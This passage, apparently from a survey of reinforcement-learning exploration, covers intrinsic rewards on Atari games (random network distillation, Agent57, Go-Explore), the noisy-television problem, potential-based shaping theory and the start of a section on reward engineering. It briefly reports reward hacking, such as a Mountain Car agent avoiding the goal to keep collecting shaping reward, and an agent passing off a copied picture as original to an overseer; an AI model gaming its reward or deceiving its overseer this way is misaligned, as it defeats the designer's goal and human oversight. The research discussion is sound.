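| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The new bonus clearly helped on the first three games and made little or no difference on the others. Training with it also took about 2 billion frames, roughly 20 times as many as the pseudo-count agent used. But an agent trained on the bonus alone, without the game's score, still found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge.

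Part of the result came from how the researchers combined the two rewards. If the return from novelty stops at "game over", an agent that dies loses the reward for anything it might still discover, so it may avoid risky jumps. They therefore let the novelty return continue into the next game. The return from the game's score should still stop at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. The agent estimates the two returns separately and adds them, which also allows each to have its own discount factor. Raising the discount factor for the game's score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved results, but then raising the novelty discount factor as well made them worse.

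Curiosity can train an agent without any task reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with features from an inverse model, and in 70% with features from a random network. In Super Mario Bros., one agent discovered 11 levels. When two curiosity-driven agents played each other at Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game's emulator broke down.

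Curiosity may work unusually well in games. The researchers suggest that designers make games so that players who look for new things also make progress. In Breakout, hitting bricks makes new patterns, while losing the last life brings back a wall that the agent has seen many times. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones. The researchers also had to hide the end of each game from the agent, because that signal alone can give away a lot about the task. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough for a high score.

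### Agent57 and Go-Explore

In 2020, two very different programs passed human scores on the whole Atari benchmark. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, describe the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games. Its intrinsic reward, which comes from an earlier agent called Never Give Up, multiplies two kinds of novelty:

r(intrinsic) = r(episode) × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The first factor measures how much the current state differs from others in the same episode, and it resets each episode. The second, α, uses random network distillation to measure novelty over all of training. α multiplies the reward and never falls below 1, so the agent still has a reason to travel widely in every episode, even after states become familiar over the long run.

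Never Give Up did well on hard exploration games but badly on some others. In a game called Surround, it played about as well as a random agent, although an agent without an exploration bonus achieved the best possible score. Badia and colleagues therefore let Agent57 choose how much to explore. It learns 32 policies, each with its own bonus weight β and discount factor. At the start of every episode, a separate algorithm picks one, favouring those that have recently scored well in the game itself. The agent can therefore mostly stop using the bonus in games where it doesn't help.

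Agent57 needed an enormous amount of play to reach high scores. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that the agent scored about 3,100 in the game Alien after a billion frames and about 253,000 after 90 billion. A faster successor, MEME, reached about 41,000 in 200 million frames and 84,000 in a billion.

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) describe in *First return, then explore*, doesn't need an intrinsic reward. It shrinks each screen to a coarse image and groups similar screens into a *cell*. It then repeats these steps:

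1. Pick a cell from an archive of cells reached so far, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Restore the game to the moment when it reached that cell.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and keep the better route whenever it reaches an old cell again.

Afterwards, a second phase of training turns the best routes into a policy that still works when the game has some randomness.

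Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with an earlier record of 11,618 under the same test conditions. When its cells used extra game knowledge (the room, the player's position, the level and the keys held), it averaged 1,731,645, more than the human world record of 1.2 million. On Pitfall!, where earlier agents had scored nothing under the same conditions, it averaged 6,954 without the extra knowledge and 102,571 with it. Ecoffet and colleagues note that Agent57's tests were easier because the games were mostly deterministic.

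They also compared Go-Explore with a count-based bonus. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, and earned a reward only for doing so. The agent with the bonus used the same cells as Go-Explore and trained on a billion frames, 50 times as many, but it never earned the reward or even learned to grasp the object reliably. Go-Explore found the reward for all four shelves, and the final policies succeeded in 99% of trials. The comparison was uneven because only Go-Explore could jump back to an earlier moment, which no physical robot can do. But random actions from the right starting points were enough, so getting back to new states seems to be harder than recognising them.

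### The same bonuses on 60 games

Most of these results compare whole systems, which differ in their learning algorithms and training time as well as their bonuses. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) isolates the effect of each bonus by adding it to the same agent, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. The researchers trained the agent for 200 million frames on each of 60 Atari games. They followed the usual practice of tuning each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and using the same settings for every game.

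The bonuses worked on Montezuma's Revenge, where pseudo-counts and random network distillation each averaged close to 5,000 points. Random network distillation, the newer bonus, was therefore no better than pseudo-counts. On the six other games with sparse rewards, ε-greedy exploration did about as well as any bonus, and on Gravitar it did clearly better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses improved performance on a few and reduced it about as much on others.

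These scores from a quarter of the way through training illustrate the pattern. The last column is for NoisyNets, which adds adjustable noise to the network's weights and does not change the reward.

| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | Curiosity module | Random network distillation | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 1,161 | 2,790 | 2,493 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 951 | 991 | 904 |
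| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 3,332 | 5,037 | 4,433 |
| Asterix | 5,722 | 4,959 | 5,932 | 6,489 | 13,982 |
| Robotank | 62 | 5 | 61 | 62 | 64 |

To check whether tuning on such an extreme game had made the bonuses too strong for ordinary games, Taïga and colleagues retuned two of them on five easier games. Scores on those five improved, but the bonuses still gave little benefit elsewhere. Extending training to a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either, except for random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge.

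They suggest that better learning algorithms had made the bonuses partly redundant. Rainbow stores its experience and replays surprising moments more often, so it can learn from a rare success without a bonus for repeating it. Researchers had classed these games as hard for exploration because DQN failed on them, but DQN may have failed on some of them for other reasons.

The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to random network distillation. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an earlier version of the study, says that it tested only the bonus, without other techniques that were critical to the method's original score. And since β was the same in every game, the results don't count against agents that adjust it, as Agent57 does. But they make it hard to credit the bonus for Agent57's success, because that agent also had far more data,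 longer planning horizons and a better way to learn from distant rewards.

### Noisy televisions and blank walls

Suppose a curious agent, rewarded for its prediction errors, watches someone toss a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, so it keeps getting reward however long it watches. This is usually called the *noisy television* problem, after an imagined screen of random static that such an agent would never leave.

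The curiosity study tested agents in a nine-room maze with a single reward at the far end from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal. Features that identify the agent's own actions don't solve this problem, because the agent itself causes the noise by changing the channel.

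Randomness in a game's controls can have the same effect as the television. In the tests of random network distillation, the game sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random. The agent with the forward-model bonus learned to go back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, because at the boundary it couldn't predict which room it would be in after the next step. This explains its score of 400, far below that of the agent with no bonus.

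Random network distillation avoids this trap because its target f always gives the same output for a given image, so f̂ can eventually learn that output for both rooms. But a television with an endless supply of different pictures could probably still keep the agent watching for a long time, since each picture is new. Visit counts have the same weakness. Learning progress and information gain deal with noise more directly, because they reward only what the agent learns. Burda and colleagues chose not to reward learning progress because it takes a lot of computation at large scale.

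Even genuine information may be useless to an agent. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the value of information as how much it increases the return an ideal agent could expect. Learning every programme on the television therefore has no value if none of them helps with the task. Searching a part of a maze that turns out to be empty does have some value, because it leaves less to search.

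Some designers reward an agent for accurate predictions, which is the opposite of rewarding curiosity. In a dangerous environment, this can help by teaching the agent to avoid surprises. In a safe environment, it can lead the agent to sit in front of a blank wall, where it can predict everything. Lidayan and colleagues explain that the reward is based on the assumption that unpredictable places are bad, so it helps only where that is true. A designer who doesn't know whether it is true can combine a penalty for unpredictable states with a reward for gathering information.

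### Bonuses that are too large or fade too soon

The harm a bad bonus does depends on its weight, β. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.99. With β = 0.1, watching the coin forever is worth 0.1 × 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 2.5, so the agent should never go to the goal, even if it is one step away. With β = 0.01, watching is worth 0.25, and the agent should prefer the coin only if the goal is more than about 140 steps away.

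The right weight β for the bonus is hard to guess. Taïga and colleagues found that the best values on Montezuma's Revenge ranged from 0.00005 for random network distillation to 0.1 for one kind of pseudo-count. To keep the bonus on a steady scale, Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic return varies. Other designers reduce β during training or let the agent choose it, as in Agent57. Even a well-tuned bonus can have odd effects once the agent has collected all the points it has learned to get. The agent with random network distillation began jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience.

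A bonus also has to last until the agent finds the goal. As the agent explores, its counts rise and its prediction errors fall, so the bonus shrinks whether or not the agent has found the goal. Taïga and colleagues think this explains why some scores on the hard games fell during longer training. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of the game at once, they trained f̂ on only part of the data, because training it on all of the data would have made the bonus shrink faster.

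Ecoffet and colleagues describe two related problems. In *detachment*, an agent loses track of places it had only begun to explore. For example, it may explore half of one passage and then spend thousands of episodes in another. To get back to the unexplored half, it has to cross ground where it has already used up the bonus, and its network may have forgotten the way. In *derailment*, the agent's own random actions stop it from getting back. If a route takes 100 exact steps and each step carries a 5% chance of a fatal random move, the agent succeeds in only 0.6% of attempts. Go-Explore's archive addresses detachment, and its rule of returning before exploring addresses derailment. Agent57 counters the fading bonus by renewing part of the intrinsic reward in every episode.

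Some discoveries need a plan that no local bonus encourages. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. The last two doors block the way out, so the player has to save two keys for them by walking past two easier doors and giving up the points for opening those. The bonus for saving a key was too small to make up for the lost points, and the agent with random network distillation only occasionally finished the level.

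### Exploration methods in 2025 and 2026

Simple random exploration is still common because it is often good enough. Caron and colleagues describe intrinsic rewards as perhaps the most popular approach for cases where it is not. Their own 2025 method uses information gain to plan ahead. The agent learns several possible models of its environment, simulates sequences of actions in them, and prefers sequences expected to yield both reward and information. It can head for a distant place where it expects to learn something, whereas an agent with an ordinary bonus must first reach that place by chance and then learn to return. The method clearly beat the alternatives in their tests, which included sparse-reward and pure-exploration tasks.

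Caron and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, the information-gain bonus shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain about its environment. A bonus that never fades can keep the final policy from being the best one for the task. The method needs models that are good enough to plan with and that measure their own uncertainty reliably, which is harder to achieve for rich images than for small control problems. Some researchers have begun trying exploration bonuses on language models, where a correct final answer can be as rare as the key in Montezuma's Revenge.

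## Are intrinsic rewards principled or hacks?

People call intrinsic rewards principled in several senses, and a reward can meet one of these standards while failing the rest. They may mean that the reward follows from a theory of how an ideal agent would act under uncertainty, that it provably leaves the best policy for the task unchanged, that an agent with this reward will find a good policy within a known time, or that the agent will gather the most useful evidence its environment offers.

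### How an ideal agent would explore

The corridor robot's policy depends only on the square it stands on. An agent that doesn't know its environment also needs to take account of what it has learned so far. A *Bayes-adaptive decision process*, an idea from the 1950s, adds this knowledge to the state. The agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each environment it might be in, and updates these probabilities with experience. Its state is its physical situation together with its full history of states, actions and rewards. A policy specifies an action for every possible history, which makes it a complete learning algorithm. The best policy maximises the expected return over the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning. It needs no exploration bonus, because it already explores exactly when the expected benefit is greater than the reward it expects to give up.

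Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed gives a reward of 21 per step. A bush grows nearby, and each move between the plants costs 5. There is a 10% chance that the bush gives 150 per step, and otherwise it gives nothing. The caterpillar has to take a bite to find out. With γ = 0.95, its main options are:

| Plan | Return if the bush has food | Return if it has none | Expected return |
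|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the weed forever | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| Move to the bush and stay there | 2,845 | −5 | 280 |
| Try the bush, then eat at the better plant | 2,845 | 351 | 600 |

The ideal caterpillar tries the bush, even though it will probably find nothing there.

Many standard algorithms, including Q-learning, would miss the third plan. Lidayan and colleagues model them as agents that choose the best fixed policy under their current beliefs, as if they would never learn anything more. Such an agent compares 420 with 280 and stays on the weed. It never finds out what is at the bush unless a random action takes it there.

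An intrinsic reward can correct this mistake. Suppose the designer adds a one-off novelty bonus of 150 for the first bite at the bush. By the same arithmetic, moving to the bush now looks worth 280 + 0.95 × 150 = 422.5, just enough to exceed the value of the weed. But if the chance of food were 5%, the ideal caterpillar would still try the bush, which would be worth about 475, while the agent with the bonus would value moving there at only 280 and stay put. The right size for the bonus depends on how much the agent stands to gain from the discovery, which a visit count doesn't measure.

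Ideal exploration can also leave the best option undiscovered. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying on the weed is worth 42 and trying the bush only about 14, so a caterpillar that discounts future rewards this heavily should stay on the weed, even if the bush is better.

### Information and opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a Bayes-adaptive state into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what the physical state would be worth to an ideal agent that had learned nothing yet. The *value of information* is how much the agent's history changes that value.

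For a caterpillar on the weed, the value of opportunity is 600. If it already knew that the bush had food, it could expect a return of 2,845, so the information would be worth 2,245. If it knew that the bush was bare, it could expect only 420, so the information would be worth −180. On average, knowing about the bush in advance is worth 62.5.

In this scheme, extra rewards help by correcting an agent's mistakes about one or both parts:

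| Mistake the reward corrects | Examples |
|---|---|
| The agent undervalues information | Visit counts, prediction error, information gain, skill discovery, bonuses for random actions |
| The agent undervalues certain states | Rewards for getting closer to a goal or for keeping the ball |
| The agent overvalues certain states | Penalties for surprise or for overextended joints |
| The agent undervalues information and certain states | Bonuses for completing a necessary subtask for the first time |
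| The agent undervalues information and overvalues certain states | Empowerment |

Empowerment is in the last row because it equals the variety of the agent's actions minus the uncertainty about which action it took, given the result. The variety term encourages the agent to try different things. The uncertainty term keeps it away from situations where its actions stop having predictable effects, such as being caught by a predator. This explains why, in an experiment that Lidayan and colleagues cite, agents trained on empowerment hid from a predator in a tiny corner of the room. If empowerment only drew agents to places where they have the most influence, they should have preferred the middle.

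The scheme also explains failures. A driverless taxi penalised for surprise would avoid Times Square because the changing adverts there are unpredictable, even though they are harmless.

Theory justifies using intrinsic rewards, but it doesn't supply their formulas. An ideal agent's calculation doesn't contain a squared prediction error, so a designer who uses one is assuming that surprising things tend to be useful in that kind of environment. To calculate the true value of information, the designer would have to solve the Bayes-adaptive problem, which is infeasible in all but tiny environments because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

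### Potentials that depend on what the agent has seen

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but the original theorem covers only potentials that depend on the physical state. Novelty depends on the agent's past. Lidayan and colleagues therefore define the potential φ on the whole history h, so that the extra reward at step t is

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

They prove that a reward of this form never changes which learning algorithm is best over the agent's life, and that any other form changes it for some combination of environments and rewards.

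This first theorem is useful for *meta-learning*, in which one program trains another program to learn. Lidayan and colleagues tested it on a gambling task with two levers. One lever pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and a neural network has ten pulls to find the better one. At first, the networks tried both levers too often, so the researchers set the potential to the number of times the network had pulled the first lever that paid out. With this potential, the networks learned sooner to stick with a winner and still reached the best strategy. When the researchers used the same number as a plain reward, the networks stuck with the first winner even when it was the worse lever and had paid out by luck, and they never reached the best strategy.

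The first theorem isn't enough for ordinary training, where designers care about the agent's final policy in each episode. The history carries over from one episode to the next, so an agent may gain by ending each episode with a high potential. For example, if the potential were the latest prediction error, the agent could finish every episode in front of the noisy television.

A second theorem rules this out for potentials that never fall and have an upper limit. Suppose an agent faces 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, and its potential is the number of different levers it has tried. With γ = 0.9 and 50 levers tried, a new lever earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 51 − 50 = −4.1 and an old one earns 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5. The new lever's advantage of 0.9 stays the same until the agent has tried all 100 levers. After that, every pull earns a shaping reward of −10, so shaping no longer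 favours any lever.

The general proof uses the same idea. A potential that never falls and has an upper limit can rise by any given amount only a finite number of times. So for any ε > 0, the most that a policy can gain from further rises eventually drops below ε during training. After that, a policy that maximises the shaped return comes within ε of the best possible return on the task.

In the experiment with 100 levers, agents with this potential tried more levers than agents without it and then settled on the right one. Agents with a bonus for varying their last ten pulls, which isn't potential-based, kept switching between the right lever and the others.

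Lidayan and colleagues also tested the idea on Mountain Car, in which a weak car in a valley must first back up one slope to gain enough speed for the other. The agent receives −1 per step until it reaches the flag, for at most 200 steps. They added three different rewards for moving away from the bottom of the valley, and ran each ten times:

| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom | The car climbed higher early on, then learned to avoid the flag and go on collecting the reward |
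| Current distance, used as an ordinary potential | No reward hacking, but no faster learning |
| Greatest distance so far, used as a potential on the history | The car reached the flag sooner, without reward hacking |

The ordinary potential probably failed because the car loses reward every time it rolls back, and it has to roll back to build up speed. The greatest distance the car has reached so far doesn't decrease when it rolls back.

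This is good evidence that the method can work, but the problem has only two state variables, position and speed, and the designers used their understanding of the task to choose the potential. A potential may also stop rising either because the agent has seen everything or because it has stopped exploring. The theorem covers agents that go on to maximise the shaped return, but it doesn't guarantee that a given agent will do so.

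Prediction error goes down as well as up, so it isn't a suitable potential. Lidayan and colleagues replace it with two potentials. One is the error of a fixed model, which makes unfamiliar states attractive. The other is the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples, which rewards real learning. In an eight-state world with a noisy television, agents trained with the original curiosity reward, at a high enough weight, reliably learned to watch television. With the two potentials, agents learned to reach the goal sooner than agents without any extra reward. The researchers picked the fixed model and the examples by hand, which would be harder to do in a large environment.

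### Taking the bonus back

An earlier method lets the agent keep its bonuses during the episode and subtracts their total at the end. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that this leaves the best policies unchanged as long as no bonus depends on the agent's later actions. The condition excludes empowerment but allows most other intrinsic rewards, including random network distillation. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the method to a wider family of methods, which can instead subtract each bonus after a fixed delay.

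The deduction has to undo the effect of discounting. If an agent earns a bonus of 1 on each of the first three steps of a four-step episode, with γ = 0.9, the bonuses contribute 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 to the return. The deduction on the fourth step has to be 3.72, because discounting shrinks it to 2.71.

A large deduction at the end of every episode can teach the agent that the places it reaches late are bad, although those are often the places it most needs to explore. Forbes and colleagues therefore first subtract the average bonus from every step, so that the expected deduction is zero. They tested this version on a small grid where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. The bonus was larger for squares the agent had visited less often in the current episode.

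| Training | Steps to learn, small bonus | Final episode length | Steps to learn, large bonus | Final episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Never learned | – |
| Plain bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Bonus with deduction | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

The runs with the large bonus also had a higher discount factor, which made the task harder, so even the agent without a bonus failed. The deduction clearly helped in those runs. With the small bonus, the deduction slightly slowed learning but gave slightly shorter routes than the plain bonus.

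A year later, the method failed a harder test. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of keeping the bonus from changing which policy is best on Montezuma's Revenge: deducting the bonus at the end of the episode, deducting it after a delay, and fading it to zero over training. None did better than plain random network distillation. Deducting at the end probably failed partly because episodes in that game are long. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a deduction of about 23,000.

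Lidayan and colleagues object to the deduction for a different reason. What an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next, so a reward for information shouldn't go back to zero when the episode ends.

The 2025 paper proposes a method that leaves most of the bonus unchanged. The agent keeps separate estimates of its future task reward and its future bonuses. The method changes a bonus only if it would make a worse action look at least as good as the best one, or make one of the best actions look worse. This beat plain random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge. The older result that only potential-based rewards are safe in every environment still holds, because the method adjusts the bonus to the task at hand. But the method's guarantee applies to the true values of the actions, and an agent that still needs to explore usually has inaccurate estimates of them.

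*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) aims for a similar result by adjusting the weight of the task reward. The method trains one policy on the task reward alone and another on the task reward plus the bonus. It increases the weight when the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than the other, and decreases it when that policy earns more. On 61 Atari games, an agent with random network distillation beat an agent trained on the task reward alone with a probability of 0.49. With the adjustable weight, the probability rose to 0.65.

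That is the strongest result across many games for any method in this group, but it comes without a proof. Ideally, the method would require the policy with the bonus to match the best possible policy for the task. Nobody knows that best policy, so the program compares the policy with the bonus to whatever the other policy has learned so far. If both are stuck at a mediocre score, the comparison won't reveal it. The gains were also less consistent when Chen and colleagues used the Intrinsic Curiosity Module instead of random network distillation.

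A bonus that fades by itself doesn't need any of these repairs. Caron and colleagues proved that as the information-gain bonus shrinks to zero, the agent's value estimates approach those for the task alone. But the fading can be slow, and the rate they guarantee depends on how smooth the environment's dynamics are and how many numbers describe a state and action. For one plausible degree of smoothness (2 in their notation), halving the bonus at that rate takes eight times as much data with two such numbers and 128 times as much with ten.

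### Can a bonus guarantee fast learning?

Visit counts have the best claim to this standard. In 2008, Strehl and Littman analysed an algorithm that adds the usual visit-count bonus, β/√N, to the value of every action. The agent records the results of its actions in a table and plans as if the table were accurate. The algorithm has a guarantee that Caron and colleagues describe as *PAC-MDP* (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct"). With high probability, the number of steps on which the agent does much worse than the best policy is at most polynomial in the number of states and actions, the required accuracy and the length of the planning horizon.

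The proof relies on optimism. If β is large enough, the bonus outweighs the likely error in the table, so the agent almost never underestimates an action. When it picks an action that looks good, either the action is nearly as good as it looks and the agent does well, or the agent is relying on entries in the table that it has rarely tested and soon collects more data on them. Each entry needs only a limited number of visits to become well tested, so the agent can make only a limited number of serious mistakes. In the corridor, cutting the bonus to a tenth of its starting size for all 30 pairs of square and action takes 3,000 visits.

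Caron and colleagues point out that the argument relies on a table with a separate cell for each pair of state and action, which works if the environment is small or the designer can divide it into a manageable number of cells. On Atari screens, a pseudo-count can replace N, but then the guarantee would depend on how good the density model is. Estimates may also stop being optimistic when a neural network produces them. The network's estimates for different states affect one another, so when one action turns out badly, the estimate for a state the agent has never visited may fall too, and the agent may never go there. Finally, the proof assumes that the agent finds the best plan for its current table, whereas a network only improves its policy in small steps.

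Bonuses can still help without a theoretical guarantee, as they did in Montezuma's Revenge. But the theory of count-based bonuses gives no reason to expect a general advantage from bonuses computed by neural networks, and Taïga and colleagues found none. Bahrpeyma finds the same gap across research on reward shaping, which has few results on when an extra reward makes the best policy easier to find.

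Exploring with a worst-case guarantee also differs from exploring ideally. A counting agent with a large enough bonus would try the caterpillar's bush even at γ = 0.5, where an ideal agent wouldn't.

### An alarm that curious agents fail to check

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask what evidence an agent would gather if it maximised an intrinsic reward perfectly, leaving aside how agents learn.

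In their main example, a machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. *Inspection* reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then blanks the display. *Play* keeps the display on, and the display responds to button presses with partly random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so playing with it reveals nothing about the machine. In both modes, the agent notices the alarm if it rings.

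Viteri and colleagues compare policies by whether the records from one could replace the records from another. By this test, inspecting the machine is strictly better exploration than playing. An agent that inspected the machine could convincingly imitate the records of an agent that played, because it can simulate the display from the known rule and copy in what it heard from the alarm. The agent that played cannot imitate the inspector's records, because it would have to guess what inspection would have found. However long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later or never ring.

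Agents that maximise several familiar rewards nevertheless choose to play:

- *Visit counts.* The reward is 1/√(N + 1), where N is how often the agent has seen the same observation in this run. After inspection, it sees almost nothing but zeros. Over 10,000 steps, this earns about 200 in total, while pressing one of the play buttons throughout earns about 340. Viteri and colleagues prove that the best policy skips inspection whenever the run lasts at least 64 steps.
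- *Surprise.* The random display stays hard to predict, so the agent skips inspection at every discount factor below 1. This is the noisy television again, except that here the agent also gives up its only chance to learn the answer.
- *Empowerment.* The buttons control what appears on the display, and inspection would end that control.

Rewards for changes in belief do better. An agent that maximises its discounted information gain always inspects. The same is true of three other rewards that measure how far the agent's probabilities move at each step, but two of them fail in another example. Four coins lie hidden, and the agent can either see all four at once or see three of them one at a time and never see the fourth. Without discounting, the agent's total rewards are:

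| Reward for a change in belief | All four coins at once | Three coins, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Squared changes in probability (the *Brier* reward) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |
| Squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities | 1.5 | 1.76 |

With either of the last two rewards, the agent earns more for updating its beliefs in several small steps than for learning everything at once.

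Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain and the Brier reward always favour better exploration if the number of possible worlds is finite, the agent's prior gives each of them some probability, and the rewards are summed without discounting. All three conditions matter. The alarm could ring after any number of steps, so there are infinitely many possible worlds, and without discounting every policy ends up with the same two bits of information. Discounting makes inspection score higher, but in other cases it can favour getting less information sooner. At γ = 0.9, two bits gained in ten steps' time count for only 0.7, less than one bit gained now.

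These results are about artificial machines and perfect optimisation. An agent in training usually gets many attempts, and Viteri and colleagues note that its training history may contain evidence that its final policy would not collect. The count in their example also ignores which action led to an observation. If the count treated inspection as a separate, untried action, an agent might inspect in at least one attempt.

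Their standard also differs from the value of information in Lidayan and colleagues' theory, because it gives credit for any evidence that could matter to some decision, even one outside the designer's task. Under the theory, an ideal agent has no reason to inspect the alarm if nothing in the task depends on it.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rises with every improvement in exploration, however many worlds there are. They prove that no general algorithm can calculate such a score. In tests on 22 small sets of worlds, a simplified version led to better evidence than the Brier reward in 18, tied in two and did worse in two, but it had no wins in an earlier benchmark.

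### Should the agent's reward match the designer's goal?

All four standards assume that the task reward is correct and evaluate a bonus by what it adds to that reward or takes away from it. Singh, Lewis and Barto questioned this assumption in 2009. In their *optimal reward problem*, the reward function is a tool for producing good behaviour and need not match the task metric. According to Lidayan and colleagues, Singh, Lewis and Barto concluded that the best reward depends on the agent's properties and on what its possible environments have in common. A limited agent may therefore achieve the designer's goal better by training on a different reward.

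In the caterpillar example, an agent that plans as if it will never learn anything more gets a return of 420 when it is given only the task reward. If we add the bonus of 150 for the first bite at the bush, the agent tries the bush and its expected true return rises to 600. So this agent does better at the designer's goal when its reward differs from that goal.

The same bonus can hurt a better agent that doesn't have the weakness the bonus makes up for. Suppose the chance of food is only 2%, so that trying the bush returns about 400 on average, compared with 420 for staying on the weed. The limited agent stays on the weed despite the bonus. An agent that can plan through its own learning would also stay there without the bonus, but with it, the agent goes to the bush and loses about 20 on average.

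On this view, an intrinsic reward is a hack in the sense that it compensates for the agent's limitations, and we should judge it by how well the agent performs with it. This fits the evidence on Atari, where bonuses helped less when added to stronger learning algorithms. But the view gives no formula for the best reward, so the designer has to search for one. Booth and colleagues' study of the Hungry Thirsty grid showed that the results of such a search can carry over poorly to another algorithm or discount factor.

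### A verdict on each standard

| Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Derived from ideal behaviour | Partly met. Theory explains why agents need rewards for information, but most of the formulas are rough substitutes for its value. |
| Leaves the best policy unchanged | Met by some constructions, such as bounded, increasing potentials. Plain curiosity and empowerment fail. |
| Guarantees fast learning | Met by visit counts in small environments. No such proof covers the neural networks that play Atari games. |
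| Gathers the most useful evidence | Met by information gain and the Brier reward under narrow conditions. The count, surprise and empowerment rewards that Viteri and colleagues tested fail. |

Information gain is the best justified overall, but it is among the hardest to compute. Random network distillation has some of the best results on Montezuma's Revenge, but it has no comparable guarantee on any of the four standards. Intrinsic rewards for large neural networks are therefore still mostly heuristics. A designer who uses one should compare it with training on the task reward alone and measure success by the task metric.

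## Can demonstrations, human judgements or generated code replace hand-written rewards?

Intrinsic rewards can help an agent find a task reward, but somebody still has to supply that reward. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls this the *reward engineering problem*. He states it under generous assumptions, in which an overseer smarter than the agent studies a record of each episode for as long as necessary and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The problem is how to set the scores so that an agent that learns to score highly also behaves well.

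Christiano describes three basic approaches. In *direct supervision*, the overseer judges what the agent did, or picks the better of two attempts. In *imitation learning*, the overseer performs the task, and the agent receives reward for behaving the same way. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program infers which reward function the overseer's behaviour seems to maximise, and trains the agent on it.

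Even a smart overseer can be a poor judge. Suppose an agent is asked to draw an original picture but copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent needed only one picture, but the overseer would have to compare the result with every existing picture to be sure it is original. Christiano suggests showing the overseer how the agent made the picture. This is easy if the program records which images the agent looked at, but hard if the agent has memorised the image in its network's weights.

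Imitation can also fail when the agent is less skilled than the overseer. Suppose the overseer stacks blocks quickly and the tower falls 1% of the time, but the agent's tower always falls when it stacks quickly. The agent should stack slowly, but the overseer never does that, so an imitator will probably stack quickly and fail.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

An agent trained on an inferred reward could learn to stack slowly, because the reward would describe the goal instead of the overseer's movements. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose someone watches the corridor robot drive straight to a dock at the right-hand end. At least four reward functions would explain this, and they lead to different behaviour if the dock moves to the left-hand end:

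| Reward function | Best behaviour after the dock moves |
|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the dock | Drive left to the dock |
| −1 for every step until the dock | Drive left to the dock |
| 1 for each step right, −1 for each step left | Drive to the right-hand wall and stay there |
| Always 0 | Anything |

Even perfect demonstrations cannot reveal whether the demonstrator's reward includes potential-based shaping, since that leaves the best policies unchanged.

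A common way to narrow the choice of reward is to assume that the demonstrator picks each route with probability proportional to exp(return), so routes with higher returns are more likely. Suppose one route takes ten steps and another takes twelve. If the reward is −1 per step, the demonstrator takes the shorter route with probability 0.88. If the reward is always 0, the probability is 0.5. Five demonstrations of the shorter route therefore have probability 0.53 under the −1 reward, but only 0.03 under the zero reward.

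More demonstrations of the same kind can still leave some of the overseer's preferences unknown. Christiano notes that if the overseer always builds a perfect tower quickly, the demonstrations contain no evidence about whether height or stability matters more when the agent can't achieve both.

One widely used method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. If f is the classifier's probability that an action came from the expert, the agent's reward is

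log(f/(1 − f))

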